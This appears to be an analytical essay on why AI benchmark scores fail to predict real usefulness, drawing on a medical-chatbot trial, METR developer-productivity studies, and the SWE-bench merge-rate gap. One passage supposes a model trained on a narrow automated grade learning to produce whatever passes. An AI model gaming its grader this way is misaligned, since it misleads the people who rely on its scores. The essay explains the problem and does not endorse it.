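Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 90% of the time from a complete account of the symptoms, and 40% of the time from an incomplete one. Six users in ten give a complete account, so the model is right in 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 70%, of conversations. Users accept 65% of the right diagnoses. When the model is wrong, 15% of them reach the right diagnosis anyway. The share of users who end up right is

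0.70 × 0.65 + 0.30 × 0.15 = 0.50

A more accurate model would hardly help these users. If the model were always right when given a complete account, 53% of users would reach the right diagnosis, compared with 74.5% if they accepted every right diagnosis from the existing model. People can also do better than the model alone. A doctor who gave it complete accounts, accepted every right diagnosis and caught half of the wrong ones would be right 95% of the time.

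### Chatbots and medical advice

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a randomised trial that measured losses of this kind. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group relied on web searches or their own knowledge.

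Given the full scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the chatbot users but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). If a third of the chatbot users named one, then about 47% of the control group did.

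The 60-point drop in identifying conditions is more striking, but choosing the right course of action probably matters more to a patient. The gap between models tested alone and people using them was much smaller for that choice, partly because the models alone were wrong 44% of the time.

Bean and colleagues also searched the conversations for relevant conditions, to see how often the model had mentioned one to the user:

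| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% |

On average, about 26 points of the drop had occurred by this stage. The drop grew by at least another 34 points when users wrote down their answers, so at most about half of the users whose model mentioned a relevant condition named one themselves. Command R+ did worst when tested alone and best in conversation, though the margins of error in conversation overlap.

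In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned further symptoms. The models made mistakes too. Two users described a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain) in very similar words. The models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

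Users also had trouble choosing among the suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct, while users listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. Users therefore did little better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Some of the drop comes from the scoring, because an answer counted as right if it included one relevant condition, and a shorter list is less likely to include one.

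Tests without human users did not predict these results. The researchers gave the models 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions, and the scores were largely unrelated to how well users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers also replaced the users with a language model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did.

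The trial is strong evidence for the measurement account, because the exam questions tested medical knowledge and the claim was about helping the public. The concept account fits almost as well, since "can diagnose" may mean diagnosing from a doctor's written summary or from a worried person's messages. The evidence for the generalisation account is weaker. The models may have learned to diagnose only from tidy descriptions, but the users' messages may instead have lacked facts that anyone would need for a diagnosis. Giving the same messages to doctors would help distinguish these two explanations.

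The study's methods give little reason to doubt the finding itself, which rests on 2,400 responses and a preregistered plan. But they don't support conclusions about current chatbots, because participants used the tested chatbots between August and October 2024. By October 2026, according to *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026), the free models that people were most likely to use for self-diagnosis were Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using those models will also do better.

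Later tests of newer models without human users can't answer that question. Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* describes a study that tested 21 models, including GPT-5, on 29 cases in 2025. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time, but they did poorly at listing the possible conditions. *ChatGPT Is Still Not Good Enough at Giving Care-Seeking Advice* compared 16 ChatGPT models on whether a patient needed emergency care, other care or none. The best was right 78% of the time, and newer models were no better overall. *The Patient Is Always Right?* tests conversations, but a language model plays the patient, and simulated patients were a poor substitute for people in the 2024 trial.

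The effect also depends on who the users are. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for those without one. Medical students can probably judge a model's suggestions better than most patients can. But the two trials also used different cases, so we can't tell how much of the difference between their results comes from medical training.

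### Developers who were slower with AI

When users can check a model's work and redo it, its mistakes cost them time. Suppose it takes 10 minutes to instruct a coding assistant and 20 to check the result, and the user does the job by hand if the assistant has failed. If the assistant succeeds with probability p and the job takes h minutes by hand, the average time with the assistant is

10 + 20 + (1 − p)h

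With p = 0.5, a newcomer who would need 120 minutes by hand takes 90 with the assistant. Someone who knows the code and would need 50 minutes by hand takes 55. The assistant is equally good in both cases, but it speeds up the newcomer and slows down the person who knows the code.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for METR with 16 developers. They had worked on their projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks that needed doing and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with equal odds, to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, but they were free to use other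 tools or none. They recorded their screens, reported their own times and earned $150 an hour.

They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. The effect of AI is the average time with AI allowed, divided by the average time without it, minus 1. The forecasts and the result were:

| Source | Change in completion time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
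| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured effect | +19% |

The 95% confidence interval for the measured slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been very small. The raw difference was 34%, but the tasks with AI allowed happened to be somewhat harder, and the researchers corrected for this using the developers' forecasts.

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. Yet even after months in the study, they were wrong about whether AI had made them faster. Sincere reports from experienced users are therefore weak evidence that AI saves time.

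Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, already knew the code well, and worked on large, complicated projects. The slowdown was greater on the kinds of tasks they had done before. The AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that the developers relied on, such as which odd line of code had to stay to support older software. The developers accepted less than 44% of its suggestions, and three-quarters of them reported reading every line it wrote. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand.

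### Reconciling the slowdown with benchmark scores

On benchmarks, the same models looked able to do a good part of this work. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, had a time horizon of about an hour. The trial may have understated how much AI helps, the benchmarks may have overstated what the models could do, or each may have been accurate for its own setting.

The trial may have understated how much AI can help. Cursor used few tokens, so a better scaffold might have got more out of the models. Hourly pay gave developers little reason to hurry, although Becker (2025), in *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality*, reports no convincing sign of this in the recordings. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant admits to holding back important or daunting tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. More practice with the tools might also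 have helped, but the researchers found no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor.

There is more direct evidence that benchmarks overstated ability. For METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two of the trial's projects without human help. It passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 patches that METR reviewed by hand was ready to merge. Every one had at least three kinds of fault, such as missing tests or poor documentation. (METR's later study with project maintainers found the same problem on a larger scale.)

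These faults alone don't account for a slowdown. METR estimated that the patches needed 42 minutes of repair on average, while the original developers had spent about 78 minutes on the whole task. Repairing the agent's work should have been quicker than starting from scratch. But the repair times are rough estimates that reviewers made by comparing each patch with the finished human version, whereas a developer at work first has to find out what is wrong.

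The deciding factor in my calculation above was how fast the user is without help, which suggests that both results were right about their own settings. METR's time horizon compares models with skilled people who are new to the code, while the trial compared AI-assisted work with that of people who had known the code for years. Becker also suggests that developers may need a model to be right 95% to 99% of the time before they can stop checking closely. Skipping the check would save those 20 minutes on every job, so a modest rise in reliability could turn a slowdown into a large gain. Handing over part of a job also adds work if the developer must figure out how the AI did it before doing the rest.

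The trial provides little evidence about the generalisation account, because it did not measure the models' ability separately from the developers' use of them. Developers reported that AI struggled more in large, complicated code, but the trial could not test whether the models had learned rules that fail there. The unmergeable patches support the measurement account. The concept account is also plausible, since "AI helps programmers" could be true of newcomers and false of these 16 people. The researchers warned against applying their result to most developers or to future models.

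### The follow-up and later estimates

METR tried to update the result with newer tools in a second trial, described in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026). The trial began in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI changed completion times by −18% for the returning developers (interval −38% to +9%) and by −4% for the new ones (−15% to +9%). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

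The larger problem is that the trial left out some developers and tasks. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

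Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI cuts the time for half of them by 60% and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 30%. If the developer leaves out of the trial half of the tasks that AI speeds up, the other half make up only a third of the tasks in the trial, and the measured saving is 20%.

METR therefore thinks that the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates. It also believes, partly from conversations with participants, that AI was probably saving developers more time in early 2026 than a year before, but it calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. In its progress report for the same period, METR writes less cautiously that the new data suggest "material acceleration", though the more cautious wording fits the intervals better.

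Repeating the study, the usual remedy under the methods account, runs into this difficulty. When METR repeated the study with more people and newer tools, the same design was less reliable because AI use had spread. Paying participants more, or running shorter and more intensive experiments, might persuade them to work without AI for a while.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but respondents can still misjudge how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median reported increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that would have taken days and isn't very important. METR's staff, who knew about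 the first trial, reported the smallest gains in value. About 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the respondents may be unusual.

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used company records, rather than anyone's impressions, to study 718 firms that adopted coding assistants and agents at different times. Both kinds of tool raised coding productivity, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. With agents, reviews took longer and a larger share of code changes needed revision. The firms chose when to adopt the tools, so this is weaker evidence of cause than a randomised trial would provide. Still, the results suggest that a developer can write code much faster with an agent, but that colleagues spend part of the time saved checking it.

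## How to tell the explanations apart and how they combine

The firms that Chen and Stratton studied wrote code faster without producing more software, and any of the four explanations could account for this. The agents may have learned to write only familiar kinds of code, or coding productivity may be a poor measure of useful work. "Productivity" may mean speed to one person and output to another, or the finding may not hold in other firms. To choose between these explanations, researchers have to change something that should affect the result under only some of them. The table lists six changes and what should happen after each if one explanation is the main reason a claim failed.

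| Change | Generalisation | Measurement | Concept | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the items | Score falls if the model relied on surface features | Score falls if the model had memorised answers | No change | No more change than between repeated runs |
| Change their structure but not their difficulty | Score falls | Score falls if the old items covered too little | People disagree about whether the claim covered the new items | No more change than between repeated runs |
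| Correct the grader | Little change | Score moves, and the corrected claim holds | Little change | Little change |
| Improve elicitation | Failures on unfamiliar problems remain | Score rises if poor settings held it down | People still disagree about "can" | Old reports of failure stop holding |
| Fix the definition before testing | Claim still fails | Claim still fails | Claim holds | Fewer lucky findings |
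| Repeat the study with a current model | The same weakness returns | The same error returns | The same disagreement returns | The finding changes |

### Results that count against each account

The generalisation account is less plausible when a model does as well on problems with a new structure as on old ones of equal difficulty. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) mentions two results that point this way. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch keeps secret, although developers probably never trained them on it. They also do nearly as well at building large programs in rarely used programming languages as in common ones. Epoch is less sure how well models do on tasks less like their training, such as those that are hard to verify.

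If a claim still fails after someone has repaired the test, the measurement account can't be the whole explanation. Removing the impossible puzzles from *The Illusion of Thinking* eliminated most of the River Crossing failure, but the Tower of Hanoi failure persisted in a fairer test. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, after finding errors in 42% of them (*FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*). Scores rose across the board and the ranking stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied (2026), so the errors had concealed some ability.

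The faulty problems lowered scores only slightly in 2024, when every model scored under 2%. Even if no model could have solved any of them, correcting them would have raised a score of 2% only to 2/0.58, or 3.4%. Claude Fable 5 scored about 88% on the hardest problems in the corrected version, so almost all of the improvement must have come from better models and better settings.

The concept account is wrong about a case if everyone agreed on what the claim meant and it failed anyway. Definitions can change some scores a great deal. Steel.dev lists a run by Claude Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2, a test of operating a computer, at 77.9% with partial credit and 41.7% when only complete success counts. (The run used modified tasks and grading, so it isn't comparable with official results.) A buyer who took 77.9% to be the share of tasks completed would overestimate that share by about 36 points. But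 if the buyer and the developer had agreed to count only complete successes, expected 41.7% and got 20%, clearer wording would not have helped.

The methods account is weakened most when other groups can reproduce a finding but it fails when someone extends it. LIMR's gain in mathematics came close to this pattern, since it held up over ten runs but disappeared on the next year's exam.

### Changes that fit two accounts

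When rewording lowers a score, the model may have memorised answers or may have relied on surface features. Researchers can tell these apart by testing the model on new items of the same kind and difficulty, written after its training data ends. Suppose a model scores 90% on the old items. If it had memorised answers, its score should fall on the new items, perhaps to 60%, and changing their structure as well should make little further difference. If it had learned a narrow rule based on surface features, its score should stay near 90% on the new items and fall only when the structure changes.

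Repeating a study with a current model usually changes several things at once. Paul reported a score of 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3, and by September OpenAI reported 99.9%, but the scaffold and the budget had changed along with the model. Researchers could tell how much the model and the scaffold each contributed by running the old and new models in both the old and new scaffolds. This is often impossible a year later because companies withdraw old models.

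A corrected test may also measure something slightly different. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it accepted a "slight change in the quantity being estimated". If a model's time horizon differs between the two versions, the reason may be that the new version is more accurate or that it measures something else.

Fixing the definition in advance also prevents two kinds of mistake. It keeps readers from taking the claim to mean more than the developer intended and researchers from choosing whichever definition of success gives the best result. If claims become more reliable after such a rule, the concept account and the methods account can both explain the improvement.

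### Dividing up the coding gap

The gap between coding scores and useful code is the best case for this kind of analysis because METR's maintainer study measured both on the same patches. The models' pass rate on SWE-bench Verified's tests was 34.9 percentage points higher than the rate at which maintainers would have merged their work. METR adjusted for strictness by dividing the merge rate by 0.68, which reduced the gap by 10.7 points, to 24.2. If m is the unadjusted merge rate, then m/0.68 − m = 10.7 points, so m is about 23%. The models therefore passed the tests in about 58 of every 100 attempts, and maintainers would have merged about 23.

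The 35 missing patches divide roughly like this:

| Part of the gap | Points | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Strict or inconsistent maintainers | 11 | Reviews of human fixes |
| Good patches that the tests rejected | 2 | Reviews of failed patches |
| Bad patches that the tests accepted | 12 | A rate from other submissions |
| Working patches that maintainers would refuse | 10 | The remainder |

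The 11 points tell us nothing about AI in particular, since human work that projects had already merged suffered the same losses.

Known grader errors explain perhaps 14 of the other 24 points. METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests, but its maintainers would have merged a failed patch for one issue in 27. At that rate, they would have merged 1.6 of the 42 failed patches in every 100 attempts, or about 2 after allowing for the maintainers' strictness. The other 12 points are much less certain. They come from assuming that a fifth of the passing patches were wrong, which is the share that the extra tests in *SWE-ABS* rejected among the best submissions. Some of those rejected patches may have been good, and more bad patches from METR's weaker models may have passed the tests.

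The test score is much higher than the merge rate. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified can't explain more of this gap, because they lower the test score.

That leaves about ten patches that work but that maintainers would still refuse, for reasons such as bad style or ignoring a project's conventions. Better elicitation, including improved prompts and a reviewer's comments, might make all ten acceptable or almost none. It might also fix some of the 12 bad patches, because an agent can often repair a bug once it is told about it. The share of the gap due to elicitation therefore overlaps with the share due to the grader.

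Other studies don't settle how large that share is. In *Harness or Model?* (2026), changing the scaffold moved Claude Opus 4.8's score on 80 private tasks from 48.8% to 50.0% and GPT-5.5's from 55.6% to 54.4%. Both differences are well within the margins of error of about ten points. But the study graded patches with hidden tests, so the scores wouldn't reflect whether a scaffold produced tidier code.

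*Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that real projects had merged 73.5% of the agent-written changes it studied, compared with about 40% of the test-passing patches in METR's study. Refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, is a different task from fixing a bug. People may also have chosen suitable tasks for the agents or asked for revisions before merging, so we can't attribute the difference to feedback.

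*ExpertCrowd-SWE*, from November 2026, grades patches roughly as a maintainer would, but it has not yet run every model in one scaffold, varied the reasoning effort or checked the graders against an independent judge. Nobody has shown the same maintainers patches from one model written with and without style instructions, and with and without a round of comments, so the ten points have not been attributed to any one explanation.

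The size of the gap also depends on what counts as useful. When METR counted every patch that maintainers judged more than 80% of the way to mergeable, the unadjusted gap shrank from 34.9 points to 23.8. This 11-point difference spans several rows of the table, since a patch with a small bug and a patch with clumsy names might both qualify under the looser standard.

Leaked answers probably contribute little here. A model that has memorized the reference fix will pass the tests, and maintainers should accept its patch as often as the human original. The leak matters when someone extends either figure to a project whose fixes were not in the model's training data.

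Even a merge doesn't guarantee useful code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged fixes that agents had written to speed up slow software, and nine produced no significant gain or made matters worse. Maintainers may also judge code differently when they know an AI wrote it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) surveyed reviewers on how readily they would accept changes that had passed automatic checks. For refactoring, 146 rated the AI-written change lower than the human one and 21 rated it higher. METR hid the source of its patches, so this preference can't explain METR's result, but it could widen the gap in ordinary use.

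### Causes that add, multiply or hide one another

The points in the coding table add up because each patch belongs in only one row. Causes that add up can also partly cancel each other. Suppose GPT-5.2 would have solved all 82 of the faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified under fair tests, and that its 31 successes on almost impossible tasks were due to leaks. Then the faulty tests lowered its score by 16.4 points and the leaks raised it by 6.2, so the score was 10.2 points too low. Removing only the leaks would have made the score less accurate, because it would have been 16.4 points too low.

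One model can also have several problems at once. *ContextBench* (2026) reports odd behaviour by the coding model Devstral 2 and suggests two causes. The model may have seen SWE-bench tasks or fixes in training, which would raise its score. It may also have learned to work in a different kind of scaffold, leading it to make false assumptions about the state of the system, which could lower its score.

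Fixing one fault in a test can cause another. Graders often cut off the internet so that an agent can't download the real fix. But *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) points out that if the grader supplies only the software packages the reference fix needs, a correct fix that needs a different version of a package may fail to build, and the grader then marks it wrong.

Losses multiply when each one removes a share of what the others leave. *Frontier Lag* uses this rule to calculate that nine features at 95% each capture 63% of a model's capability, and nine at 90% capture 39%.

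Gringras and Salahshoor also give an example based on published scores. They start with Claude Opus 4.6, which averaged 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified, and apply nine downgrades that together retain about 12% of its capability. The result is a score of 9.9%. Four of the factors are:

| Factor | Share retained | Change of model mixed in with it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4 |
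| Model tier | 0.88 | Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffold | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

Together these four retain 29%, so the other five must retain about 42% of the rest.

Gringras and Salahshoor warn that all four factors in the table include a change of model, so the 0.53 for the scaffold doesn't measure the scaffold alone. Six of the nine factors are estimates based on the nearest public comparisons. The calculation also assumes that the factors are independent, but they interact and can compensate for one another, as when more thinking time may make up for part of what a poor scaffold loses. The 12% shows how quickly moderate losses could accumulate, but it isn't an estimate of what a typical study misses.

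When losses multiply, no factor removes a fixed number of points. Downgrading the scaffold first lowers the score from 80.8% to 42.8%, a loss of 38 points, while downgrading it last lowers the score from 18.7% to 9.9%, a loss of about nine. Whether the scaffold "accounts for half of the gap" therefore depends on the order of the changes.

One cause can also completely hide another. *Frontier Lag* compares the nine features to ceilings at different heights, where only the lowest limits the result. If the scaffold deletes a model's reasoning after every move, as the official one for ARC-AGI-3 did, letting the model reason for longer may help little. A tester who tried only longer reasoning could wrongly conclude that reasoning doesn't matter on the task.

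To find out how two causes combine, researchers have to change them separately and then together. Suppose an agent solves 20% of tasks, 30% with a better scaffold alone, and 40% with a larger budget alone. With both changes, it should solve 50% if the gains add and 60% if they multiply. If it still solves 40%, the better scaffold helped only with tasks that the agent could also solve with the larger budget.

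### How one cause leads to another

The four accounts can also describe stages of the same failure. Suppose a company wants a model that "can program" but never decides what that includes. Almost any coding test then seems adequate, and the company picks a narrow one that software can grade. Its developers train the model on similar tasks, using the grade as the reward, and the model learns to produce whatever passes. The score rises, the company announces that AI can program, and other people repeat the claim before anyone has tried a different test.

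There is evidence for several of these links. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* describes training environments that researchers built from coding benchmarks, including one where the model's reward depends only on whether its patch passes. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (2026) cites a study in which training for one coding benchmark gave limited gains on others, though it doesn't establish why. The last link fits the finding in *Frontier Lag* that about half of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general.

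*Frontier Lag* also found that 8.9% of papers in medicine, law, education and scientific reasoning combined three weaknesses. They tested a model about a generation behind the best, left out important settings or used weak ones, and drew a conclusion about AI in general without a human comparison. The figure rises to 36.8% if either a general conclusion or a missing human comparison counts as the third weakness. These weaknesses may share a cause, such as a small budget, without one leading to another. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't follow any claim from paper to paper, and no study described here has traced one through the whole sequence.

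If the sequence is right, the timing of a remedy matters. Defining "can program" carefully at the start could lead the company to test and train the model more broadly. Doing so after the announcement would correct the claim but wouldn't change what the model had learned.

### Epoch AI's "ten minute AGI"

*Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Epoch AI, 2025) was an early attempt to weigh rival explanations for a gap of this kind. METR had found that the best models could do roughly hour-long tasks half of the time. Most emails take less than an hour to write, yet people were still writing them. Epoch gave three reasons: time horizons differ between fields, they shrink when a job requires reliability, and real tasks are bundled with others.

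To show that time horizons differ between fields, Epoch cited an analysis of chess that would have given the computers of the early 1990s a horizon of hours or days. It also cited OSWorld, on which people scored about 73%, typically taking under two minutes per task, while the best AI scored 42.5%. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different absolute horizons, and it expects horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

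The OSWorld example has not lasted as well. Epoch expected scores above 85% by the end of 2025. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which uses a later version of the test, shows Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on 1 August 2026. The forecast was right about the direction of scores, but probably several months too early. A particular weakness can disappear within a year or so even when the general reason for expecting such weaknesses is sound.

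Epoch's argument about reliability extends METR's fitted curve. Raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% multiplied the odds of success by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, and divided the horizon by about four, from an hour to 15 minutes. At 99%, the odds are 99:1, so the same curve gives a horizon of about 36 seconds. Epoch called this a naive extrapolation. METR doesn't report horizons at 99% because doing so would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result.

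In later data, much of GPT-5's 50% success rate, like that of Claude Opus 4.6, reflected differences between tasks, which is closer to Epoch's first reason. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. A user who can learn which tasks it always completes can rely on it for those. If it failed at random, the user would have to check its work every time.

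The argument about bundled tasks has held up best. An Epoch AI writer reviewed emails they had received and found that a model couldn't answer a job offer without knowing whether the recipient wanted the job, or follow up on a conversation it hadn't heard. Experienced developers in METR's 2025 trial had the same problem when models lacked unwritten knowledge of their projects. In August 2026, Epoch reported from its own polling that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task. The argument predicts this, but habit or company rules could also explain it.

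Epoch gave less attention to the possibility that people underuse AI. It cited a survey in which 58% of those who had never intentionally used AI at work said that the tools were "not helpful, required or used" there. People could give that answer because they had found the tools useless or because their employer had never offered them, so it is poor evidence against underuse.

A better test would be to give an email assistant its user's calendar, past conversations and preferences, then count how many drafts the user sends unchanged. If missing context is the main obstacle, that number should rise sharply. If it doesn't, researchers could have the assistant draft each reply several times. Repeated failures on the same emails would suggest that the model can't handle that kind of email, while failures scattered at random would suggest that it is unreliable.
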